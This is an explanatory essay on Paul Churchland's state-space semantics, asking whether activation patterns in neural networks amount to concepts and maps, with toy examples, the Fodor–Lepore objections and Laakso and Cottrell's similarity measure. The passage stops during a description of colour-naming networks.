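# Neural-network state-space semantics: do learned activation patterns amount to concepts and maps of the world?

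## What is an activation space, and what must a concept do?

State-space semantics, developed by the philosopher Paul Churchland, is a theory of what gives the internal states of a brain or an artificial neural network their meaning. Churchland holds that a state's meaning depends on its position relative to the other states the same system can be in, much as a town's place on a map depends on its distances from other towns. Judging the theory requires understanding the geometry of a network's activity and what philosophers and psychologists expect a concept to do.

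### The geometry of a network's activity

An artificial neural network consists of simple elements, called units, in successive layers. Each unit has an activation, a number that gives its level of activity at the moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on connectionism (an older name for this approach to the mind), describes how activity flows through the layers. The activations of the input units stand for features of something outside the network, such as the brightness of each dot in a picture. The input units pass their values to a "hidden" layer, whose units compute values of their own and pass those on, until the signal reaches the output units. Every connection has a weight, a number that multiplies whatever travels along it. In the usual design, a hidden unit's activation is therefore

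a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are the incoming activations, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and f is a fixed function, for example one that turns negative totals into zero.

Suppose a small network has three hidden units and receives pictures of an apple, a plum, a hammer and a saw. Each picture produces one activation in each hidden unit, and the list of these three numbers is the picture's activation vector. The values below are invented.

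| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Distance to apple | to plum | to hammer | to saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.22 | 1.28 | 1.16 |
| Plum | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| Hammer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Saw | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.16 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 |

The distances come from treating each activation vector as a point. Each unit has its own axis, so the three numbers are coordinates in a three-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space (philosophers also say "state space"). As in ordinary space, the distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences along each axis. Apple and plum differ by 0.2, 0 and 0.1, so the distance between them is √0.05, or about 0.22. The fruits lie close together, as do the tools, and every fruit is at least 0.99 from every tool, so the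 four points form two clusters. A real layer may have thousands of units, and therefore thousands of axes, but the arithmetic is the same.

A region is a part of the space, such as all the points nearer to the average of the two fruits, (0.8, 0.8, 0.15), than to the average of the two tools, (0.15, 0.15, 0.8). A direction is a line through the space along which some property increases. In this network, patterns become more fruit-like along the direction from the tools' average to the fruits' average. Moving from one average to the other adds 0.65 on units 1 and 2 and subtracts 0.65 on unit 3, so the difference between fruits and tools is spread across all three units.

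A network typically starts with random weights, which would put the four pictures in no useful arrangement. A training program compares the network's output with the right answer, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The weights persist, whereas an activation vector exists only while the network is processing its picture. Because the weights determine where every picture falls in the space, including pictures that played no part in training, training in effect leaves behind an arrangement of the space. It might also produce an output unit that adds hidden units 1 and 2, subtracts unit 3, and signals "fruit" when the total exceeds 0.5. The apple would then score 1.6, the plum 1.3, the saw −0.4 and the hammer −0.6.

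There is more than one way to measure distance in an activation space. Neuroscientists map patterns of brain activity into spaces of the same kind, and Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, warns that no single similarity space is the correct one for comparing such patterns. Some of what researchers see depends on the measure they choose.

### Reading the space and changing it

When an activation space has too many dimensions to visualize, researchers often use a linear probe, a linear model trained to predict a property of the input from activation vectors. They keep the network's weights fixed, collect activation vectors for many inputs with and without the property, and find the weighted sum of activations that best distinguishes the two groups. If that sum also works on inputs not used to find it, the layer's activations contain information about the property along some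 direction.

The toy network shows why the held-back inputs matter. The activations of units 1 and 3 add up to 1.0 for both the apple and the hammer, and to 0.9 for both the plum and the saw. A probe that draws its line at 0.95 therefore sorts the four pictures perfectly by whether the object's English name has more than four letters, although the network has never received a word. Unless four points in three dimensions all lie in one plane, a flat boundary can separate them into any two groups, so a perfect score on these four pictures is no evidence that the network represents the grouping.

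An intervention is a deliberate change to activations during a run, made to see how the output changes. Adding 0.5 to units 1 and 2 of the saw's vector and subtracting 0.5 from unit 3 raises the output total from −0.4 to 1.1, so the network signals "fruit" even though its input is a picture of a saw. To test the name-length line instead, we can add 0.05 to units 1 and 3 of the original vector. The probe's classification changes to "long name", but the output total stays at −0.4 because the two additions cancel. The probe has detected a difference that does not affect the output unit.

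A probe can also find only the properties that researchers think to look for. Sparse autoencoders, a newer tool, are meant to avoid this limitation.

### Four demands on a concept

Whether the fruit cluster counts as the network's concept of fruit depends on what a concept must do. *Review Essay* (Stainton and Viger, 2000) summarises five requirements from Jerry Fodor, and *Furnishing the Mind* (2006), a critical notice of Jesse Prinz's book of the same title, gives seven from Prinz. The two philosophers disagree about much else. Fodor holds that most concepts have no inner structure, while Prinz holds that concepts derive from perception. But both require that concepts apply to things, combine with one another, and can be shared between thinkers. Both also allow for concepts to be learned, and a trained network clearly learns. Four requirements matter for activation spaces.

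A concept sorts cases. Someone who classes an animal as a bird can use what she already knows about birds, such as that it may fly off. The toy network can sort too, but sorting alone is easy. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of speech sounds. English speakers hear a sharp boundary between /r/ and /l/, but they can hear it without having a representation of /r/ that they could use in deliberate thought. On that view, a system can divide its inputs cleanly without having a concept of either category.

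A concept is also about something, which makes mistakes possible. What a state is about is usually called its content. If a picture of a tennis ball produces the vector (0.7, 0.7, 0.2), a tenth of a unit from the plum, the network signals "fruit". The network is wrong if the content of that state is *fruit* but right if it is *round thing*, and the positions of the five points do not settle which it is. Poldrack explains that neuroscience has the same difficulty. A natural scene on a computer screen strongly activates the primary visual cortex, but that fact alone does not show whether the region detects edges, scenes, or images on screens. Investigators narrow the options by testing elements of the stimulus separately, but they can test only the options they have thought of.

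People can be wrong about a kind of thing as well as misclassify instances of it. Someone who believes that arthritis occurs in muscles can still be thinking about arthritis. For this reason, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science separates the psychologist's question of what information people use to sort things and draw inferences from the philosopher's question of what a concept refers to and why. Most philosophical answers to the second question appeal to something outside the head, either an informational link with the world or the history of learning or selection that shaped the thinker's behaviour. If these answers are right, a complete description of someone's inner states would not be enough to determine the content of their concepts.

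A concept must be able to combine with other concepts. The best-known version of this demand is Gareth Evans's "generality constraint", which says that anyone who can think that the apple is red and that the hammer is heavy can also think that the apple is heavy. A point in the toy space stands for a whole picture, and it is not obvious which part of that point "the apple is heavy" and "the hammer is heavy" would share.

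The last requirement is that different people can have the same concept, and that one person can keep a concept over time. Prinz gives two reasons for this in *Furnishing the Mind*. Communication would fail if no two people attached the same concepts to their words, and explanations of behaviour that hold for many people ("they went to the kitchen because they wanted fruit") need those people to want the same thing. The toy network may not meet this requirement, because a second network trained from different random weights might do the same task with its five hidden units in quite different roles. The apple's coordinates in one network would then mean nothing in the other.

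### Definitions, prototypes and exemplars

The oldest theory identifies a concept with a definition, a set of conditions that every member meets and nothing else does. For example, a bachelor is an unmarried man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) attributes the theory's appeal to its economy, since the same components explain how people learn a concept, how they sort things with it, and what it refers to. But few proposed definitions survive scrutiny. Philosophers still have not agreed on a definition of knowledge to replace the traditional one, which Edmund Gettier attacked in 1963.

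Psychologists objected instead that if membership is a matter of meeting conditions, all members should be equal, but people do not treat them as equal. People judge an apple a more typical fruit than a plum, and they confirm more quickly that an apple is a fruit. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* adds that learners pick up typical members first and master a category more easily when taught with typical examples. Definitions are consistent with these findings but do not explain them.

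The psychologist Eleanor Rosch built a research programme on these typicality effects. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) asked where typicality comes from. They had 400 students list attributes of items from six everyday categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing), with 20 items per category and a minute and a half for each item. Four of the categories had only one attribute that held for all 20 members, and the other two had none. An item's "family resemblance" score was high if many other members shared its attributes. These scores correlated closely with earlier ratings of typicality, with rank correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. The five most typical fruits had 16 attributes in common, while the five least typical had none. Rosch and Mervis suspected that people feel sure a definition must exist because they think of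 the best examples, which do have a lot in common.

In the same paper, other participants rated the similarity of every pair of items in five of the categories, and a scaling program placed the items in a space so that distances reflected the ratings. The items with the most family resemblance were nearest the centre (correlations of 0.89 to 0.95), as was the name of the category. The axes of these spaces were hard to interpret, unlike the centre. This result bears directly on activation spaces because it is about as close as 1970s psychology came to picturing a concept as a place. However, experimenters built these spaces from ratings, and Rosch and Mervis said plainly that they were not offering a model of how people learn categories or form prototypes.

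Prototype theory turns these findings into a theory of concepts. A prototype is a typical or central case, and something falls under the concept if it is similar enough to that case. In the toy space the fruit prototype is the average, (0.8, 0.8, 0.15). A tomato with the vector (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) lies 0.44 from the fruit prototype and 0.70 from the tool prototype, so it counts as a fruit, though a poor example of one. In the earlier typicality ratings that Rosch and Mervis used, tomato came nineteenth among their 20 fruits and twelfth among their 20 vegetables. According to exemplar theory, people store particular examples, say a metal spoon and a wooden spoon, and compare new cases with those rather than with an average. The two theories give different results when a category forms two separate clumps, since the average may then fall in a gap where no member lies.

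Both explain typicality well and do worse on the other demands. Most people, including children, say that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog, so they must go by more than similarity. Neither explains well how concepts combine. The typical pet fish is brightly coloured, though the typical pet and the typical fish are not, and chairs bought on a Wednesday have no typical case. *Furnishing the Mind* also reports serious problems with content and with sharing. Many researchers have since settled for a mixed view, on which people use prototypes, exemplars and small causal theories as the occasion requires, and none of these determines what the concept refers to. On that view, a network whose activation space was full of prototypes would have something that human concept users also have, but this would not be enough to show that it has concepts.

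### Two claims, two tests

State-space semantics makes two claims that need separate tests. The first claim is that places in activation space are concepts. The four demands test this claim, and the fruit cluster has so far met only the first of them. The second claim is that the space as a whole is a map, meaning that the distances inside it mirror relations among things outside it.

A general argument gives some reason to expect something like the second. Poldrack takes a greyscale photograph of his cat, with about 1.5 million pixels and 256 possible shades for each, and notes that the number of possible pictures of that size far exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. No system could memorise a response to each picture. He concludes that anything that behaves intelligently must have internal states that reflect the structure of the world. The argument doesn't establish how much structure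 they must reflect, or in how much detail. A network that only has to tell fruit from tools could do so with the fruits arranged in any order in its activation space.

Either claim could therefore be true without the other. For example, a region might work as a concept of fruit even if the distances within it corresponded to nothing. A space could also accurately reproduce the relations among colours without containing anything that could be part of a thought.

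## What did Paul Churchland claim about concepts and maps in neural networks?

Churchland developed state-space semantics in work from *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989) to *Plato's Camera* (2012). He began by rejecting the idea that minds work by storing sentences and drawing inferences from them. According to *Brainwork*, McCauley's (1993) review of the 1989 book, Churchland thought sentences were a small and rather unusual part of what people know. They leave out most skills, and a theory of knowledge built on them explains little about infants or animals, which know things without having language.

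The plainest statement of the alternative is Churchland's essay *Neurosemantics* (2007), which treats concepts as points, regions or trajectories in an activation space. A trajectory is the path that successive activation vectors trace over time. The essay contrasts this view with that of "language of thought" defenders, above all Jerry Fodor, who treat concepts as wordlike elements in an inner system of symbols.

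### Three trained networks

Churchland's evidence came mostly from small networks that other researchers had built. Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski trained one to tell the sonar echo of a metal cylinder, a stand-in for an undersea mine, from the echo of a rock. The network had 60 input units, each of which received the echo's energy in one frequency band, and two output units for the classification. Gorman and Sejnowski tried hidden layers of up to 24 units. The echoes of both objects change with the angle at which the sound strikes them, which complicates the task. After training, mine echoes nonetheless produced activation vectors in one part of the hidden layer's space and rock echoes in another, and the network correctly classified most of the echoes held back from training. Churchland took the central point of each part to be the network's prototype of a mine or a rock.

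NETtalk, which Sejnowski built with Charles Rosenberg, converted written English into speech sounds. A letter can have several sounds, like the "c" in "cat" and "city", so the network received seven letters at a time and produced a code for the sound of the middle one. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units. In *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*, Patricia Churchland and Sejnowski (1990) use the pronunciation of English text to illustrate a kind of representation very different from symbols and logical inference. Patricia Churchland, also a philosopher, is Paul Churchland's wife and frequent collaborator. Paul Churchland was interested in the hidden layer. Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged its activation vectors for each pairing of a letter with a sound, then grouped the averages by distance. The vowels fell into one large group and the consonants into another.

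The training signal already contained much of the division between vowels and consonants, although nobody had labelled any letter as a vowel. The output code described sounds by features such as tongue position, and vowels tend to share such features.

Garrison Cottrell's face network is better evidence that groupings can arise without labels, and Churchland returned to it often. Churchland (2007), in *Neurophilosophy at Work*, says it had 4,096 input units, one for each dot of a 64-by-64 picture, and 80 hidden units. Isaac (2014), in *Review of Paul M. Churchland, Plato's Camera*, explains that the network learned to reproduce its input pictures, so it was given no correct answer other than the picture itself. The hidden layer had only one unit for about every 51 dots, too few to copy a picture dot by dot, so the network could succeed only by picking up regularities that held across many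 pictures. After training, male and female faces occupied different regions of the hidden layer's space, and pictures of the same person lay close together. A final layer could then use the 80 activations to tell faces from other things.

### How a region comes to work as a concept

Churchland uses an idealised case to describe how training changes a network's hidden-layer space. Many inputs are spread evenly over the input space, some belonging to category F and the rest to category G. If the weights are random, the inputs are also spread more or less evenly over the hidden layer's space, with no gap at the boundary between F and G. Training adjusts the weights until the F inputs cluster in one region and the G inputs in another, with very few in between. Pairs of inputs that were equally far apart at the input layer may now be separated by very different distances. Churchland connects this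 warping with the psychological finding that people judge two items from one familiar category to be more alike than two items on either side of its boundary, even when the measured differences are the same.

The concept of F is then the whole region into which F inputs fall, together with the distances inside it. Marginal cases lie near its edge, and a network may never receive an input that lands exactly on the prototype at its centre. Churchland offers this as an answer to Plato's question of how anyone gets the idea of a perfect F after meeting only imperfect ones. A broad enough sample of imperfect cases fixes where the centre lies.

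He adds that researchers could find the clusters without knowing what they represent, by feeding in a large random sample of inputs and seeing where the activation vectors bunch. This may work for a network with two input units, but it is doubtful for Cottrell's network, because almost every random 64-by-64 picture is visual static.

Regions also relate to each other much as concepts do. In the face network, the points for Mary, Janet and Liz all lie inside the female region, which does not overlap the male one. The layout therefore encodes that all three are female and that no female is male. Faces whose sex is hard to judge lie near the boundary between the two regions.

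Churchland also concludes that Cottrell's network has the concept of a face without having the supposedly simpler concepts of nose, eye and mouth. Each hidden unit responds most strongly to a vague pattern that covers the entire picture and already looks something like a face, and he found no unit or region that dealt specifically with noses. Children, too, learn to recognise faces before noses, and dogs before either spaniels or animals in general, whereas Locke and Hume had expected people to build complex concepts out of simple ones. *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul* (1995) introduced face spaces to general readers with a drawing whose three axes stood for nose width, eye separation and mouth fullness, and critics took this drawing for his theory of what hidden units do. He replied that he had used it first to introduce beginners to the general idea of such a space, and then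 to contrast it with real networks.

The conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. He describes the pattern each unit prefers, but nose width could still increase along a direction that combines all 80 axes. A linear probe might find such a direction even though no single unit responds specifically to noses.

In the passages that McCauley quotes from the 1989 book, Churchland gives reasons to locate a network's knowledge in its weights and also reasons to locate it in the regions of its activation space, which depend on the weights. Two networks with almost the same regions can have very different weights, and they will then change in different ways as they learn from new cases, so explaining how concepts change requires knowing the weights. But Churchland also writes that people react to the world in similar ways because they divide up their activation spaces similarly, although their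 individual connections have little in common. McCauley concludes that even an account of conceptual change cannot play down the regions as much as Churchland's remarks about weights suggest. In the later works, Churchland looks for meaning in the layout of the space.

### Filling in what is missing

A trained network can respond to part of a picture much as it would to the whole, an ability known as vector completion. A tiny invented network shows how. Its pictures have four dots, each bright (1) or dark (0), and it was trained on only two pictures, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One hidden unit adds up the first two dots and the other adds up the last two, but neither can go above 1. Each hidden unit then sets the brightness of the same two dots at the output. The first picture produces the hidden vector (1, 0) and comes out unchanged. If we cover its second dot, the input becomes (1, 0,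 0, 0). The first hidden unit still reaches 1, so the hidden vector is still (1, 0), and the output is (1, 1, 0, 0), with the missing dot restored. This works because the network learned its weights from pictures in which the first two dots always matched.

Cottrell's network similarly filled in part of a photograph of Mary, whose face was in its training set. A grey "blindfold" covered a fifth of the portrait, but the network still identified her. When researchers converted the 80 hidden activations back into a picture, the covered part reappeared, imperfectly but recognisably. Churchland infers that the network had learned information about faces in general, such as that they have eyes, and about Mary's face in particular. This seems right, since that information was no longer in the input. But a network can also fill in something that was never there, as the four-dot network would if given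 a genuine picture with the dots (1, 0, 0, 0). Churchland accepts that such completions can be wrong, and it is hard to see how any system could go beyond its evidence without that risk.

Churchland held that to recognise something is to have an activation vector that falls in or near a prototype region, which then completes the input with information the senses did not deliver. In *A Neurocomputational Perspective* he extended this account to understanding why something happens. Some prototypes are typical courses of events rather than typical objects. When a car splutters and stops, the driver may suddenly see it as a case of an empty tank. The activation that classifies the event also brings up what usually comes before and after, such as a fuel gauge at zero and an engine that will start again once someone fills the tank. For Churchland, explanatory understanding consists in having such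 a prototype activated, so the driver need not deduce anything from general laws. McCauley notes that this kind of view readily explains why people recall things so fast, since they don't have to search through a list of stored sentences.

It is less clear that Churchland's view captures the difference between finding something familiar and knowing why it happens. A sailor may recognise the signs of a storm and know what comes next without knowing the cause. Churchland can reply that the sailor's prototype leaves out causes that a meteorologist's includes, but then he has to explain how a place in activation space represents a cause. His later work relies on trajectories to do this. In networks whose later layers send signals back to earlier ones, a typical process can correspond to a typical path through the space. But such a path represents only the order of events, which the sailor already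 knows.

### From prototypes to whole maps

Churchland's earlier works explain concepts mainly through prototypes. In *Neurosemantics*, he instead gives the main explanatory role to the regions and the distances within them, which he says determine where the prototypes fall. *Plato's Camera* calls the resulting theory domain-portrayal semantics. The theory's central claim is that a whole space portrays a whole domain, and that a single point has content only through its place in the space.

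Churchland compares this with a road map. The mark for an intersection may lie in square G-17 of the printed grid, but the printer could have turned the entire road system by 45 degrees without changing what the mark stands for. Its meaning depends on its distances from the other marks. By the same reasoning, the apple's activation vector in the earlier toy network, (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), means nothing by itself. If it stands for an apple, that is because it lies 0.22 from the plum's vector and more than 1 from the vectors of the hammer and the saw.

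In the simplest case we can write the requirement as a formula. Let D(x, y) be the amount by which two things in the domain differ, let m(x) be the point that the network assigns to x, and let d be distance in activation space. The space is an accurate map of the domain if, for every pair of things,

d(m(x), m(y)) ≈ k · D(x, y)

where k is a constant, the scale of the map. A space may satisfy this closely in one area and badly in another, so accuracy is a matter of degree. Churchland does not insist on this relation or any other. He expects the brain to use many different ones, for limb positions, social relations, colours and so on, and he thinks researchers will have to discover each of them separately.

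Colour was one of Churchland's favourite cases, though he admitted that the match there was somewhat problematic. Isaac (2008), in *Prospects for Naturalizing Color*, argues that features of colour vision such as its sensitivity to context complicate Churchland's conclusions. The same surface can look different against different backgrounds, so it has no single place on the map, and the formula above does not apply to it without some amendment.

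Churchland uses the example of a car's satellite navigation to argue against philosophers who hold that a state's causes fix its content. The stored street map represents the city because its lines mirror the streets, and it would still do so if the satellite link failed. The link only locates the car on the map. The same kind of link could serve a news helicopter whose map shows peaks and broadcast towers, or a maintenance crew whose map shows sewers and water mains. Identical satellite signals would then activate points that mean quite different things, so the signals cannot determine what the points mean.

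The example shows that the immediate trigger of a state does not determine what the state represents, but it is a weaker reply to someone who asks how the map came to represent this particular city. A cartographer surveyed the streets and intended the map to represent them, whereas nobody drew the map in a network's hidden layer. Structure alone may fit more than one domain, and as Isaac points out, some hexagons represent France and others do not.

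Churchland also uses the car to explain error. If the display shows the car on San Diego's Coronado Bridge when it is in La Jolla, the map is fine and only the placement is wrong. Likewise, a network makes a single mistake when its activation vector falls at a place on the map that stands for a different kind of thing from the one that caused it. If the map itself is faulty, the mistakes become chronic. For example, people who believed that the Earth stood still saw the evening Sun move downwards, and looking more carefully would not have helped them. Churchland counts explaining chronic mistakes as an advantage over causal theories, because if a state means whatever regularly causes it, a response that occurs regularly can never be a mistake.

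This account of single mistakes still depends on knowing which kind of thing a region of the map represents, and the tennis ball example left open whether the region was for fruit or for round things. A holist can make progress by adding more points. If bananas lie near the apple and wheels lie near the tools, *fruit* fits the layout much better than *round thing*.

### Using an old map for a new subject

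*Plato's Camera* distinguishes three levels of learning. The first is the slow adjustment of weights that shapes a map. At the second level, the brain applies an existing map to things the map had never covered, which it can do without changing its weights. Isaac explains that later layers send signals back to earlier ones, so what a brain activates depends on both the senses and its current state. The same sight can therefore come to activate a different map. At the third level, language and institutions preserve, correct and pass on what individuals have learned.

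The reviewers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews point out that Newton's work on gravity is a leading example of redeployment in the book. Newton saw that the force that brings an apple to the ground might also account for the moon's orbit. A stone thrown faster lands further away. If we think of the moon as a stone travelling so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as quickly as it falls, we can apply what we know about stones to the moon. The moon looks the same as before, but it now has a place on a map that used to cover only things near the ground. Churchland judges a redeployed map by whether the expectations it produces keep agreeing with where new observations fall on it.

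This is an attractive description of what Newton did, but it explains less about how he found the right map among all those he possessed. The reviewers also doubt that Churchland needs his theory of neural networks to say such things about science. A philosopher who thought of theories as sets of sentences could describe Newton's achievement in much the same way.

### The reviewers' objections

Churchland needs a criterion for when two structures are alike, to explain both how two people can share a concept and how a map can fit the world. Isaac finds his treatment too casual because it relies on flat maps, which one can slide and turn until they coincide. But two brains will rarely devote the same number of neurons to a subject, so their activation spaces will have different numbers of dimensions. *Neurosemantics* contains an answer, because Churchland compares only the figures that the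 prototypes form, and four prototypes form a figure of at most three dimensions whether the layer has 80 units or 8,000. Churchland had a long dispute with two critics, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, over whether such a comparison has anything to do with meaning.

Isaac also questions Churchland's realism, the claim that good maps capture an objective and timeless structure in the world. The same arguments would support the more modest view that a good map is one that serves its user well. Churchland can point to the history of science, where people have repeatedly replaced partly correct maps with ones that explain and predict more, and he expects the trend to continue. But defenders of the modest view also accept that later maps predict more, so the history is not enough to decide between the two views.

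The reviewers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raise a problem about memory that looks more serious. Suppose you remember three red tomatoes falling and smashing on your kitchen floor. This memory spans several spaces, and seems to require a lasting link between a place in colour space, a place in a space of fruits and vegetables, the number three and the location of your kitchen. The reviewers argue that a structure assembled from reusable parts is what defenders of a language of thought mean by a sentence in that language. Churchland could answer that the link is itself a case of vector completion, in which activity in one space evokes the rest, and that nothing in this process resembles a sentence. He would still have to explain how the link can form after a single event when the learning that shapes his maps is so slow. Some one-off learning is easier for him to explain. A bee that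 watches another bee's dance once and flies off to the nectar might only be marking a place on a map it already has, though it must somehow keep the mark until it arrives.

Churchland argues that concepts must come from learning because a human brain has about a hundred trillion connections, far more than the genome could specify one by one. The reviewers reply that believers in innate structure have never claimed that genes set individual connections. They cite monkeys raised by masked keepers, which had never seen a face but could still tell faces apart almost normally. Churchland could accept this point without giving up much of his theory, because his geometric account doesn't require a brain to begin with random weights, and a brain with an inborn tendency to form a face space would still have one.

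The dispute over whether causal links fix a concept's content is harder to settle. Churchland argues that a simple causal link could not connect a concept with socks, because nothing about the light or pressure from socks distinguishes them from slippers, mittens and tea cosies. A system can respond reliably to socks only if it already knows a good deal about them and about similar things. His slogan is "No Representation Without at least Some Comprehension". The reviewers answer that Fodor can allow any amount of knowledge to help bring about the link, as long as the link alone fixes the content. Other theorists combine a causal theory with a second factor, such as how the rest of the system uses the state, and they could adopt Churchland's geometry as an account of what carries the content. The reviewers seem to be right on this point, because Churchland's showing that recognising socks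 depends on a structured space does not establish that the structure is the concept's meaning.

### Brown on language models

Both reviews of *Plato's Camera* criticize its science as dated. Isaac observes that its networks come mostly from the late 1980s and early 1990s, and the reviewers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews count only about thirty scientific references, a third of them from this century. In *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Matthew Brown, a philosopher who wrote his dissertation under Churchland, considers the more recent complaint that Churchland's major works on the subject predate the 2017 design used in large language models, the networks behind systems such as ChatGPT. Brown grants that this and other advances have greatly increased what networks can do, but he thinks they make little difference to the philosophy, because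 the new systems still consist of layers of units joined by weights and still work by transforming one activation vector into another.

Brown argues that if Churchland is right, some common dismissals of language models fail. Churchland holds that reasoning is transforming vectors in a space that maps the relevant subject, and that this space is the model of the world. His view would answer people who say that language models cannot reason because reasoning follows logical rules, or that they cannot know anything because they have no model of the world. Brown presents this as a starting point for discussion and allows that it may not hold up under closer scrutiny.

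The argument establishes that the framework applies to language models, in that they have activation spaces where one can look for regions and maps, but it does not show that anyone will find them. Brown reports no measurements. The search is also harder than in Cottrell's network, which produced a single hidden vector for each face. A language model produces a vector in every layer for every word or piece of a word, and each vector also depends on the words before it. Someone looking for the model's concept of a face therefore has many spaces to choose from, and the same word will have different positions in different sentences.

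Brown also points out that Churchland's examples mostly involved sights and sounds, while language models learn chiefly from text, although models that also handle images are becoming more important. A network trained on a large body of text should come to map the patterns in it, and since people put much of what they know into writing, the maps should also contain some knowledge of the world. But that knowledge is second-hand, and it arrives through language, which Churchland thought a poor medium for representing things. Brown therefore thinks Churchland's work offers grounds for criticising language models, and perhaps for improving them, as well as for crediting them with knowledge. A network could accurately map how people write about faces and still map faces poorly wherever the writing is vague or mistaken.

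## Can two networks with different neurons share a concept?

Two people can both think about dogs even though their brains differ in almost every connection. Churchland holds that a concept is a place in an activation space, so he needs a way to compare places in two different spaces. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in 1992 that he had none. One reply proposed a measurement, and researchers now commonly use closely related measurements to compare brains and neural networks.

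### The problem of shared axes

In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) quote and then answer a challenge from Fodor and Lepore, who take Churchland to mean that two concepts are similar if they occupy similar positions in the same space. They object that this helps only if we can tell when your space and mine are the same. The two spaces must at least have the same axes, and if positions are to fix meanings, the axes must stand for the same properties. Fodor and Lepore called this "the old semantic identity problem back again", because whether your axis and mine stand for the same property is itself a question about sameness of meaning.

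In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) imagine two people whose concepts of Nebraska differ in one respect. One believes that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's semantic space has an axis for nearness to Guadalajara that the second person's lacks. The distance between two points is undefined when one has a coordinate that the other doesn't. The two people can still talk about Nebraska, but no rule of geometry determines how many such differences they can have before they stop sharing the concept.

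Agreeing on the axes would not be enough to share a concept either. Two people may both consider literacy when they think about philosophers and engineers, but one may think it matters only for philosophers and the other only for engineers. Treating these opinions as separate from the concepts would require a distinction between the beliefs that make up a concept and all other beliefs, and Fodor and Lepore think there is none.

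They also ask why a space should have one set of axes rather than another. A psychologist could locate the typical apple in a space of colours or the typical red in a space of fruits. The choice of axes affects which items lie close together. If we replace the nose-width axis in Churchland's drawing of a face space with one for the owner's weight, faces that look alike will no longer do so.

State-space semantics must also explain what gives an axis its meaning. Placing apples high on a redness axis is in effect saying that apples tend to be red, and Fodor and Lepore take Churchland to hold that links of this kind fix the concept of an apple. The same links can't also fix the meaning of the redness axis, because the explanation would then be circular. Giving redness a position in another space only postpones the question, since that space has axes too. Churchland can say instead that the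 axis means *red* because of its causal relations to red things. Fodor and Lepore don't object to that, but they ask why the concept of a dog shouldn't likewise get its meaning from its causal relations to dogs. If it does, the concept's position in the space isn't needed to explain its meaning.

One way out is to allow only sensory properties as axes. Fodor and Lepore suspected that Churchland believed this deep down, and they thought it far too much to concede. Jesse Prinz, who holds that concepts derive from perception, argues in *Empiricism and State Space Semantics* (2012) that this kind of empiricism is not as unworkable as it appears and may allow Churchland's theory to withstand the objections, though he adds that it raises further concerns about the theory. Sense organs respond causally to the world, which would be a reason to explain the axes causally and everything built on them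 by position in the space. People with the same senses would also have the same axes. But nearness to Guadalajara is not a sensory property, and two creatures with different senses would still have no axes in common.

### Comparing distances instead of axes

The philosopher Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, whose face network Churchland had often discussed, replied that the axes don't need to match. If meaning depends on relative position, points in two spaces represent the same thing when they have the same pattern of distances to the other points in their own spaces, regardless of what the axes mean or how many there are. We can measure this representational similarity by listing the distances between every pair of points in each space and correlating the two lists.

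The fruit and tool pictures can illustrate this. Network A is the earlier toy network, with three hidden units. Network B, also invented, has two hidden units and gives the apple the vector (0.1, 0.9), the plum (0.3, 0.8), the hammer (0.9, 0.2) and the saw (0.7, 0.1). No coordinate in A corresponds to any coordinate in B. Network C has the same vectors as B, but with the plum's and the hammer's swapped.

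| Pair | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple–plum | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.06 |
| Apple–hammer | 1.28 | 1.06 | 0.22 |
| Apple–saw | 1.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plum–hammer | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Plum–saw | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Hammer–saw | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.81 |

The correlation between two lists of distances a and b, whose averages are ā and b̄, is

r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(b − b̄)²]

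where Σ means the sum over all pairs. The average distance is 0.83 in network A and 0.69 in network B. For these two networks the top of the fraction comes to 0.895 and the bottom to 0.899, so the correlation is just under 1. For networks A and C the top is −0.438 and the bottom is again 0.899, which gives about −0.49. The result stays the same if we slide, turn, mirror or uniformly enlarge either space.

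Churchland had a similar measure, which Townsend describes in *Representation in Neural Networks* (2023). For each pair of prototypes, it divides the difference between their distances in the two networks by the sum of those distances, then averages the results and subtracts the average from 1. This measure does depend on scale. If one network's layout is the same as another's but twice as large, every pair contributes a third, and the similarity is only 0.67. Townsend compared the two measures, found that they can disagree, and preferred Laakso and Cottrell's.

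The activation spaces of networks B and C contain exactly the same four points and differ only in their labels. To distinguish such networks, Laakso and Cottrell assume that we know which stimulus produced each point, so their method can compare two networks only on stimuli that both have received.

### The colour networks

Laakso and Cottrell tried the method on networks that learned to name colours. Spectrophotometer readings recorded the light from each colour sample at 61 wavelengths between 400 and 700 nanometres. The 627 samples form 196,251 pairs, so each network had that many distances to compare with another's. Each network had five output units, for red, yellow, green, blue and purple.

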